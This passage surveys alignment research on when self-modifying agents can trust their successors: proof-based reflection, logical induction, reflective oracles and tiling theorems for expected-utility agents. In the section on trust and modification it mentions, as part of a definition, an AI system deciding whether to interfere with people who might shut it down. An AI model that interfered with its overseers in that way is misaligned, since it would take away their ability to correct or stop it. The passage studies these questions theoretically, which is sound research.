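Fallenstein and Kumar kept two copies of the logic apart: an inner HOL, described as mathematical data, and the outer HOL in which they reasoned. In outer HOL they assumed a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking all subsets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A universe of that size is a model of inner HOL, so everything inner HOL proves is true in it. Showing that a sentence true in this model is also true outside it was laborious. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that construct the required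 proof for any given sentence, with a few technical exceptions. Outer HOL can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", even for a false φ. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because outer HOL has an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

That principle works only once. If the proof of φ may itself assume an inaccessible cardinal, the outer logic must assume two, so each successive system must again use a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this with model polymorphism, which developed from Fallenstein's theory with the unknown number κ.

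Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. If every update has to leave the update mechanism and its proof checker alone, the designers can verify the checker once and be done. The hard case is an update that may change the mechanism too. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with every later version it permits, behaves safely through t updates. Let L(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one above another. The system installs v only after finding a proof of

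for all t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's code proves that if this sentence is provable, then

for all t, L(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

Going from "provable" to "true" therefore costs one cardinal. But the current version also has one more update to answer for than the version it installs:

1. Assume L(t+1). Then any v that the current version installs is safe through t updates.
2. Installing v is itself one update, so the current version is safe through t+1 updates.
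3. For t = 0, nothing gets installed, and the designers verify the current version's own behaviour directly.

So for every t, L(t) implies that the current version is safe through t updates. The system requires this of its successor, which can require it of the next version.

The remaining assumption is that L(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it holds in a suitable model if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much larger kind of cardinal that set theorists study. The designers have to accept the assumption from outside the system.

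The work stopped well short of building an agent. Nothing in the system has a goal or chooses between possible successors. Safe stands for any property with two variables, and the simple example given is "v is not the number after t". The work includes a full implementation of the reasoning but no operating system, and it leaves a self-modifying, self-verifying program for later.

### Changes that carry a proof

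Most self-improving agents now in development change themselves based on feedback and measured performance, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for going back to proof. Programs that can inspect and modify themselves got a bad reputation because nobody could reason about what they would do next. Amin proposes that such a program may change itself in any way, provided that each change comes with a proof that a small independent checker accepts. This has become more practical because language models can write both the change and its proof.

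The worked example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Its rules are stored as data that the running program can alter. In its notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. One proposed change makes a number in first place mean "multiply by this number", so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts the change because it comes with a Lean proof that it adds behaviour without changing existing results, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The system refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

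If each change preserves all earlier results, a thousand successive changes preserve them too. No version has to accept a later version's theorems as true, because each proof is about how an interpreter behaves, so Löb's theorem doesn't come up. The policy also preserves mistakes. If (+ 1 2) had evaluated to 4, the system would reject the correction because it would change an existing result.

Amin arranges interpreters in a tower, where each level holds the rules of the one below, and a gate at each boundary checks proposals against a policy. A program may change a gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up, which has a policy of its own. The proof kernel, which every gate relies on, stays fixed. Justifying its replacement by a kernel of equal strength would require the old kernel to prove that whatever the new one proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

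Another criterion would let the kernel change too. Milawa, a prover that Fallenstein and Kumar discuss, allows users to replace its entire checker once they have proved that the old checker could already prove every sentence the new one can. This proof compares the two checkers without claiming that either is sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. The new checker may find proofs faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow stronger checkers, but their way of proving soundness again relies on large cardinals.

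### Does using a theory commit one to its soundness?

Each of these chains of proof ends in something people accept without proof, such as an axiom about large sets or a few hundred lines of code. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about what that acceptance involves. According to the *implicit commitment thesis*, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to accepting that it is sound, even though the theory can't prove its own soundness.

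The argument for the thesis is that a person who accepts PA presumably thinks that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, from which it follows that all its theorems are true. It would be strange to use PA while declining to say that its theorems are true. On this view, the soundness schema only states what the person already accepted.

The argument against the thesis starts from finitism. Finitists accept calculations with whole numbers, and general claims whose every instance a calculation can settle, but are wary of anything more complicated. Logicians usually represent their position by primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, which allows proof by induction only for statements that a calculation can settle. Let φ(n) be a statement of any complexity, and suppose that φ(0) holds and that whenever φ holds of a number, it holds of the next. PRA can derive φ(3) from these assumptions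 in three steps, and it can prove that such a derivation exists for every number. If the finitist also accepts the soundness schema for PRA, in the form with a variable, it follows that φ holds of every number. This is induction for φ, and since φ could be any statement, the finitist now has PA. If the thesis were right, nobody could consistently stop at finitism, yet stopping there seems coherent.

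Defenders can reply that a finitist accepts PRA's theorems one by one but never accepts PRA as a whole. That seems right, but the same is true of a proof-based agent, which acts on each theorem as it finds it and has no attitude toward T itself. The argument for the thesis also uses a notion of truth that covers every sentence of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem PA can't define that notion. Designers have it, so the thesis is much more plausible for them than for the agents they build.

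Designers who accept the thesis for T must also accept it for T+1, and so on. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman followed such sequences past every finite level and showed that, in a technical sense, they eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But proving a particular sentence this way requires picking the right description of an infinite level, and recognizing it can be as hard as settling the sentence.

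## Trust in one's own reasoning as a matter of probability

The agent with the two registers turned down a good chance of $20 because it couldn't act on high confidence. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász asked what changes if a system assigns a probability to every sentence and can also form sentences about those probabilities.

The four researchers started from Tarski's theorem that a language can't define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express "this sentence is false". One standard response is to allow sentences that are neither true nor false. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the researchers object that this leaves many ordinary sentences about the system itself undefined, along with the paradoxical ones. They argue that assigning probabilities instead loses less, because people already have to treat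 most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to φ. The language also has a symbol for P, so "P(φ) is below 0.3" is a sentence with a probability of its own. The researchers require P to be *coherent*. This means that someone could produce it by spreading a total weight of 1 over all the possible interpretations of the language and taking P(φ) to be the weight of those in which φ is true. They also require P to give probability 1 to the axioms of T. The last requirement is the reflection principle, for every φ and all fractions a and b:

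If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.95, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.94 and 0.96, and also between 0.9499 and 0.9501. The principle does not make the system certain that the probability is exactly 0.95.

Let Q be the sentence "You assign me a probability below 30%", so that Q is equivalent to P(Q) < 0.3. The trick that lets L refer to itself also produces Q.

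1. If P(Q) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it is below 0.3. That is what Q states, so P(Q) would be 1.
2. If P(Q) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that it is above 0.3. Q would then be certainly false, so P(Q) would be 0.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so P(Q) is exactly 0.3.

Setting P(Q) to 0.3 removes the contradiction. The system is certain only that P(Q) lies in every open interval around 0.3, and each of these intervals contains numbers on both sides of 0.3. It gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that P(Q) is slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that P(Q) is 0.3 or slightly above. "Slightly" means by less than any ordinary positive fraction, so the interpretations in which P(Q) is below 0.3 contain nonstandard numbers, like those in the Procrastination Theorem. Since P(Q) is exactly 0.3, Q is false, although the system gives it a probability of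 0.3.

The four researchers presented this result in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* repeats the argument for every threshold up to and including 1. *How to express self-referential probability* handles such sentences differently. It adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth and leaves some comparisons open, so a sentence may count as having neither a probability above 0 nor one below 1.

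### What the existence proof supplies

The principle is useful only if some assignment of probabilities P satisfies it. Each P has a corresponding set of coherent assignments that are certain of every correct interval statement about P, and P satisfies the principle if it belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists under certain conditions.

One of these conditions explains the open intervals. If a sequence of assignments gives φ the probabilities 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on, approaching 0.3, then any open interval around 0.3 contains all but finitely many of these values, so certainty about the interval carries over to the limit. The statement that the probability is exactly 0.3 is true at the limit but false for every assignment before it, so the proof would fail if it relied on exact values.

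The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to calculate it, and no program could even approximate it. A coherent P gives probability 1 to everything T proves and 0 to everything T refutes. A program that could approximate P to within 0.1 could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether its estimate for each is above or below one half. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for a consistent system with ordinary arithmetic. The researchers also didn't show how an agent that rewrites itself would use such probabilities.

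The system also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle, although its designers can know that it does. Let R be the sentence "P(R) is below 1". If P(R) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and so of R, which is a contradiction. P(R) is therefore exactly 1. If the system were also certain of the reflection principle, and knew that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, it could repeat this argument and become certain that P(R) is 1. That is the negation of R, so P(R) would have to be 0, which is another contradiction. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes it as an open question whether a system could satisfy some weaker principle and be certain that it does.

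### Where Löb's argument stops

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong worked out what happens to Löb's theorem when belief replaces proof. Write □ₐφ for "P(φ) is at least 1 − a", so that a is the amount of doubt allowed. The three derivability conditions become:

- *Necessitation*: if the system is certain of φ, it is certain of □ₐφ for every a above 0.
- *Distribution*: doubts add up. If □ₐ(φ → ψ) and □_b φ hold, then so does □₍ₐ₊b₎ψ.
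- *Internal necessitation*: if □ₐφ holds, the system is nearly certain of □₍ₐ₊b₎φ for every b above 0.

Internal necessitation is the condition that fails in its original form, under which whatever is provable is provably provable. In the probabilistic version, each step adds a doubt b, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Armstrong assumed this weaker version because the existence proof doesn't establish it. Ahrenbach's logics for reflective agents drop the condition altogether.

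The small loss is enough to stop the proof. Suppose the system is certain of "if P(φ) is at least 0.8, then φ". Let L be equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 0.9, then φ". Lines 1 to 8 of Löb's proof give "if P(L) is at least 0.91, then φ", and they work equally for any other fraction above 0.9. Concluding L in line 9 requires the same statement for exactly 0.9, which no choice of b gives.

A broken proof doesn't show that a theorem is false, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. The system assigns probability 0 to 0 = 1, and by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below 0.01. It is therefore certain of the conditional "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because it is certain that the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for this kind of belief, the system would be certain that 0 = 1, and it isn't. By contrast, T can't prove the corresponding conditional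 about proof, □⊥ → ⊥.

This doesn't extend to beliefs held with probability exactly 1. The system is certain of R, but R states that the system is not certain of R, so R is false. A system can therefore satisfy the reflection principle and still give probability 1 to a false sentence. It is also wrong about its own certainty, because it gives probability 0 to the true statement "P(R) = 1". If its knowledge of its probabilities were exact, b could be zero and Löb's proof would go through. The change to probabilities helps only agents that will act on less than complete certainty, such as 0.999, because they can at least know what they believe.

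The reflection principle covers only a system's knowledge of its own present probabilities. A parent also needs to know how likely φ is, given that its successor, after more thought, assigns φ a high probability.

### Prices that no trader can beat

Coherence is too strong a requirement for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This fact then follows from any sentence, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must give it at least the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner would therefore already know every digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead requires probabilities to improve with time and to become coherent only in the limit.

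Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, a slow theorem prover for some formal system Γ publishes more theorems, and the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A trader is a strategy, computable in time polynomial in n, that turns the day's prices into orders to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, where an outcome is possible if the theorems published so far don't rule it out. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader exploits. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), such prices can be computed for any theorem prover.

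Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and on day n the three claims about its output on input n cost $1.10 in total. A trader can sell one share in each, collect $1.10, and eventually pay out $1 on the true claim. If the total were this high on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat the deal forever. The criterion therefore requires the total to approach $1, even if nobody can run the program in time. How the dollar is divided among the three claims depends on what patterns an efficient trader could find. For digits of π that are too far out to compute and no efficient method predicts, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

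The algorithm that produces the prices also relies on fixed points. A trader's orders have to vary continuously with the price, so a trader who buys when a share is cheap and sells when it is expensive must stop trading somewhere in between. Each day, the algorithm merges more traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

The sentence about 30 percent becomes a series of sentences, one for each day: "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents". Traders buy when the price is below 30 cents and sell when it is above, so the price converges to 30 cents. Each day's price is a definite fraction, so each sentence is either true or false, and anyone can check which later by rerunning the algorithm. On the day itself, no efficient trader can tell whether the price will be below 30 cents. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning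 to about 30 percent.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a computable counterpart of the reflection principle. If the price of the nth sentence in a series lies between two bounds, and not too close to either, then the price of the statement that it does approaches $1 as n grows.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

The self-trust theorem concerns the market's own later prices. Let f(n) be a later day than n, let φₙ be the nth in a series of sentences that a program can write down quickly, and let p be a probability. Then

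Eₙ(φₙ · [P_f(n)(φₙ) > p]) ≳ p · Eₙ([P_f(n)(φₙ) > p]).

Eₙ is the average value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. The sentence φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and a claim in square brackets is treated in roughly the same way. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Dividing both sides by the last factor shows that, on day n, the probability of φₙ, given that its price will later be above p, is at least about p.

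Suppose that on day n a share in "the later price of φ will be above 90 cents" costs 20 cents. By the theorem, a share in "φ is true *and* its later price will be above 90 cents" should cost at least about 18 cents. If it cost only 15 cents, a trader could buy one share of the combined claim, sell nine tenths of a share of the other, and gain 3 cents. If the later price is 90 cents or less, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 3 cents. If it is higher, the trader owes 90 cents but holds what is now effectively a share in φ, which sells for more than that. The trader makes money either way, so prices that repeatedly broke the rule by this much would be exploitable.

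This trader profits by reselling the share, so it never needs to find out whether φ is true. The theorem therefore guarantees only that earlier prices are consistent with later ones. Other results connect prices with truth, such as the result that the price of every theorem approaches $1.

The value in square brackets can't jump from 0 to 1 at p. Take the sentence "on day f(n), my price will be at most 90 cents", with p at 90 cents. If its price that day is above 90 cents, the sentence is false, so the left side of the formula would be 0. But the market gives about a 10 percent chance to a price slightly above 90 cents, so the right side would be about 0.09. The theorem avoids this by having the value rise gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow range above p. The paradoxical sentence's price ends up so close to 90 cents that the value stays near 0. The gradual rise serves the same purpose as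 the open intervals in the reflection principle. The theorem also gives little information when a high later price is already very unlikely, because both sides are then close to zero and the error may be larger than either.

The market does not rely on the general inference from "provable" to "true" that a proof-based parent needs. Its prices come to reflect its later prices because traders exploit any pattern of failure to do so, and the researchers proved the theorem from outside the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to mathematicians, who usually manage to trust their future reasoning fairly well.

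### Believing that no contradiction will turn up

The market also forms a view about the system its theorem prover uses. For any computable function f, if Γ is consistent, then as n grows,

Pₙ("Γ has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1.

If f(n) is 10 to the power of n, then on day 100 this sentence covers every proof of up to 10 to the power of 100 symbols, far more than anyone could check. The price still has to approach $1. Each of these sentences is provable, because a finite search settles it. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 99 cents, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the sentence, collect $1 and repeat. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make unlimited profit.

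Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as learning to trust Peano arithmetic inductively. They concede that the result alone is unimpressive, since a program that assumed every theory was consistent until refuted would also satisfy it. But for any series of inconsistent theories that a program can list quickly, the market's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then.

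The trust can also extend to stronger theories. Provided ZFC is consistent, a market whose theorem prover uses only PA comes to assign high probability to there being no contradiction of any computable length from ZFC. This bears on Π₁ safety claims like "at no time has the AI destroyed the world", because a ZFC proof of a false one would lead to a contradiction of calculable length. The market therefore comes to assign high probability to claims with ZFC proofs of up to n symbols holding until a time given by any computable function of n, however fast-growing. A proof-based agent reasoning in PA can't establish in general that ZFC's proofs are reliable even to this extent.

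The sentence "Γ is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, never becomes certain. Γ can't prove it or, if Γ is sound, refute it. If the price of such an undecided sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total while its possible winnings grew without bound. The price must therefore stay above some positive number. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price must also stay below some number less than $1. No better algorithm could remove this restriction. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can't also become certain of every general statement whose instances all hold.

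The market also does not check whether Γ's axioms are true. Suppose the theorem prover uses PA together with the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction". The price of that axiom approaches $1, because the prover publishes it as a theorem. For every computable f, the price of "PA has no contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" also approaches $1. The market would be certain that a contradiction exists but expect never to see it, the same mistake that Herreshoff's theories make. Experience never corrects this, because the traders settle their bets by what the prover publishes. So although the market learns to trust its own later prices, its trust in Γ comes from its designers.

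### What the guarantees leave out

All of these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day, or on every one of its first million days. Knowing only that a reasoner satisfies the criterion is therefore not enough to tell how good its prices are on any particular day. One would also need to know how fast the specific algorithm improves, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the bounds for theirs as poor and the algorithm as impractical.

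The theorems are also about infinite sequences of sentences, so they give no guarantee to a parent that must decide once whether to switch on one successor. They fit repeated decisions better. If a reasonably quick calculation reveals the outcome of each case before the market has to price the next one, the market's average error approaches zero. This could in principle cover a successor of a different design, as long as questions about its reliability kept arising and someone could settle them, whereas the self-trust theorem covers only the market's own later prices.

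Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act. It doesn't choose which questions to think about, and what an agent with such beliefs would do about its own design also depends on its preferences. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written three years after logical induction appeared, still lists trust in a much smarter successor among the major open problems.

Reflective oracles extend the 2013 idea to agents that act. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment, but as Demski and Garrabrant point out, AIXI is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include itself or another AIXI. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano described a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p, even if that program also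 consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite therefore creates no contradiction, because the oracle can answer "yes" half the time. No ordinary program can replace the oracle, but some strategies that rely on one are computable in the limit, by a program that keeps revising its answer and never signals that it has finished. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching alone, even if the players don't know which game they are in. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.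 Each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain the others, so their predictions of one another can be consistent. Two identical copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can then both cooperate, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

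## When an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers to leave itself unchanged

An agent that acts on probabilities needs a rule for choosing, and the standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Keeping the proof-based design and only replacing its proof requirement with a minimum expected value does not work, and a coin toss shows why.

### An adviser who can see the coin

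Someone tosses a fair coin where the agent can't see it. One of the agent's actions pays $50 if the coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The agent accepts any action worth at least $20 on average, so it accepts this one, which is worth $30. Now suppose an adviser who can see the coin proposes actions, and the agent checks each proposal by the same calculation. If the adviser proposes this action only on tails, the agent accepts it and gets $10 every time.

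The agent's arithmetic is correct. The action is worth $30 given what the agent knew before the proposal, but only $10 given that this adviser has proposed it. It would be worth $50 if the adviser proposed it only on heads. To find the right figure, the agent must know what its adviser can see and when the adviser speaks. The agent could work this out for a simple adviser, but the Vingean principle rules out relying on such predictions for a successor more capable than its parent.

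Proofs don't have this weakness. If the agent has proved that an action pays at least $20, that conclusion holds whether the coin lands heads or tails, no matter who suggests the action or why. Adding premises never invalidates a proof, whereas learning a new fact can lower a probability from 0.5 to 0. A proof-based parent therefore never has to ask why its successor picked one provably safe action over another. An expected-utility parent may have to, because the successor's reason for choosing an action can change the action's expected utility.

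In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only a crude extension to expected utility and left open the right decision rule for agents that maximize it. Later researchers mostly drop the threshold and ask whether an agent would expect to do better if its successor, or its own later self, worked differently.

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of modification: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to do so. The two may be the same agent at different moments, and a design tiles if the agent trusts its later self. The definition also covers people deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is, and an AI system deciding whether to interfere with the people who might shut it down. Trust depends on which modifications are available, since an agent whose only option is to damage itself will trust itself easily. An agent can also trust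 itself and be wrong, because an agent with mistaken beliefs may see no reason to change.

### Two attempts from 2018

*Tiling Agents*, the LessWrong forum's index of writing on the subject, lists two early attempts by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, from June and August 2018. In the June version, the agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. It estimates that utility with a logical inductor. Under one further assumption, for any quick program B and any fixed number of turns, the agent eventually expects no appreciable gain from letting B choose for the next that many turns.

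B has to be a program whose choices the agent can work out in advance, so B can't react to its surroundings. This restriction avoids most of the original problem. The number of turns also has to be fixed, because the proof extends trust one turn at a time and each step adds a small error. Diffractor compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. A swimmer may be sure of arriving if they keep going, but stay ashore because they fear they would give up on the way.

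Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) looks only one step ahead. On each turn the agent chooses an action and also the program that will choose on the next turn, which may be the same maximizing program or a different one. The proof assumes four things:

- The expected utility of "I take whichever action I take" equals that of the specific action the agent ends up taking.
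- The environment is fair, so learning that the agent itself will make a certain move isn't bad news about the value of that move.
- Tomorrow's agent can compute what any rival program would do, and copy it.
- Today's estimate of a plan equals the estimate that today's agent expects to have tomorrow, even on the supposition that it takes a particular action today.

An agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer to hand over to another program. If it remains a maximizer, it could find out tomorrow what the other program would do, make the same move, and hand over to the same next program. Since it picks whatever it rates highest, it would rate its own choice at least as highly as the other program's. Today it expects tomorrow's ratings to be right on average, so it expects to do at least as well by remaining a maximizer.

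Each assumption excludes a case in which an agent would want to change. For the assumption about copying, Diffractor imagines an environment that rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. If another program knows the steps and the agent can't compute them, the agent does better by becoming that program. The first assumption fails for some agents that play matching pennies against a perfect predictor. The agent wins 1 if its choice differs from the predictor's and 0 otherwise. An agent that evaluates each choice while holding the predictor's move fixed always sees that the other choice would have won. It learns to expect 0.5 from heads and 0.5 from tails, but 0 from "I make a choice".

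The proof depends on exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent explores, meaning it sometimes acts at random to learn what happens, because it then isn't always maximizing. But without exploration, its estimates for actions it never takes may be nonsense. A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* objected to the fourth assumption, arguing that supposing today that a sentence is true isn't the same as expecting to know it tomorrow, since a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. Diffractor replied that the proof supposes only "I took this action today", which tomorrow's agent can look up, but later expressed less confidence in the assumption. Diffractor also didn't know how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

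### Committing in advance

An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It therefore calculates expected utility from its original probabilities, its *prior*, even after it has made observations.

A problem devised by Vladimir Nesov shows why this matters for tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because paying would now only lose it $10. Before the toss, the same agent expects to gain $45 on average from being an agent that pays, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent pays without being rewritten, because its earlier and later selves evaluate their choices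 by the same prior, whatever the later self has seen.

Demski and colleagues prove their simplest theorem for a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete list of what to do in every situation. Theorem 1 assumes that two policies have the same expected utility if they produce the same outward behaviour. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron today so that it will turn left tomorrow, or it might pretend to solder and turn left tomorrow anyway. The assumption gives both policies the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could reward agents for rewiring themselves.

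The researchers call this result "not very satisfying". A single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so there is no later decision for the earlier self to trust. Capable agents can't work this way because they have to reason further when they encounter new situations.

In Dai's original version, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second, though it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the probability that its other press is green is below one third, red has the higher expected payoff, and it may end up with $5. It would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

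Any theorem about this version has to exclude such traps. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions looks at least as good to the agent. The conclusion follows almost at once, but Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because of an unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good.

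### Trusting a choice one hasn't made

Theorem 3 makes the agent reason about how it decides. Let *m* be a self-modifying action in the present situation, and let *n* be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: *m* fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and the action it fixes there is not itself a self-modification. Call that action *f*.
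- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: doing *m* is worth exactly as much as doing *n* now and *f* in the other situation.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent considers all pairs of an action now and an action in the other situation. It expects at least as much from "I will do my part of the best pair there", without knowing which action that is, as from the best pair spelled out.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the action it would choose in the other situation, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
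- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

Write V(x, y) for the expected utility, according to the prior, of doing x now and y in the other situation, and V(x) when nothing is specified about the other situation. Throughout, *a* stands for an action now that modifies nothing. The proof is a chain:

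1. V(*m*) = V(*n*, *f*), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the highest V(*a*, *f*) for any *a*, since *n* is one such action.
3. That is at most the highest V(*a*, *b*) for any pair, since *f* is one possible *b*.
4. That is at most the highest V(*a*, "my part of the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That equals the highest V(*a*, "whatever I judge best there"), by Action Coordination.
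6. That equals the highest V(*a*), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, since the agent is already certain that it will do what it judges best.

So no self-modification is worth more than the best action that leaves the agent as it is. Unlike in Theorem 1, the agent doesn't need to know what it will do in the other situation.

Action Coordination is a weaker condition here than in an earlier variant of the proof, which required that learning about one choice never change which action is best elsewhere. An agent that expects to press green both times violates the earlier condition, because it would switch to red if it learned that its other press was red. Theorem 3 covers this agent, because green is its best choice considered alone and is also part of the best pair.

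### What the agent has to believe about its own choice

The robot's trust in its later choice enters the argument through Faith in Joint Argmax. Without that assumption, the robot may prefer to modify itself. Suppose its best plan is to walk on today and turn left tomorrow, which is worth 10, while walking on and turning right is worth 7. Soldering would guarantee the left turn, so it can be worth as much as 10. If the robot leaves itself alone, it will take whichever turn its calculation favours tomorrow. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that this will be left, and that it would still value turning right at 7 if the calculation favoured right. Leaving itself alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so the robot prefers to solder.

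The assumption rules out this robot but allows one that would treat a calculation favouring right as good evidence that right is the better turn, so that the result is worth at least 10 on average. This is roughly what it means to trust one's own reasoning.

The agent knows that its later choice will be the one it rates highest, but it needs Faith in Joint Argmax to conclude that this choice will be as good as the best one it could fix in advance. The soundness schema served the same purpose in the proof-based design, where it would have let the parent infer "safe" from "provably safe". Unlike the soundness schema, Faith in Joint Argmax isn't ruled out by any theorem. As Armstrong observed in 2013, Löb's theorem doesn't hold for belief with less than complete certainty, so an agent can hold this belief about itself without having to believe absurdities.

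But the proof doesn't give the agent this belief either. The theorem applies to agents that already have it, much as the proof-based parent could approve its successor if it were given the schema. The belief also concerns only the agent's own estimates. Since the assumption is an inequality, an agent that overestimates the value of its future choices satisfies it more easily than an accurate one. An overconfident agent with a bad prior can therefore meet all five conditions and leave its faults in place.

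Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Deep Blue's programmers trusted it without being able to put an exact value on its next move, but the agent in Theorem 3 has to know that value or overestimate it.

They raise two other problems. First, the proof nests expectations inside expectations, so the prior has to assign probabilities to facts about itself. The 2013 reflection principle might allow this consistently, but no program can compute the probabilities it requires. Second, the limit on self-modification is severe. They expect it can be loosened considerably, though not removed for agents that learn, since an agent can't observe all the consequences of permanently changing itself in any finite time.

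### Replacing the ideal prior

Both the nested expectations and the faith assumption would be easier to justify for an ideal reasoner that knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and colleagues would like to use a logical inductor instead, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that always does what it would have committed to at the start would be relying on the beliefs it held when it was least informed.

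They want an agent that uses what it has learned since, unless it has a reason not to. To illustrate, they change Nesov's problem so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after *those* tosses, the agent should use them and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An updateless agent with an ordinary prior already behaves this way, but nobody has shown how to make a logical inductor treat the results of its own thinking like this.

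To plan for what it might come to believe, the agent needs probabilities for complete descriptions of its future prices. One obstacle is that each such description is longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for pricing these long sentences, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. They conjecture that, with a few further conditions, these rules would lead to a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

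### Allowing for error

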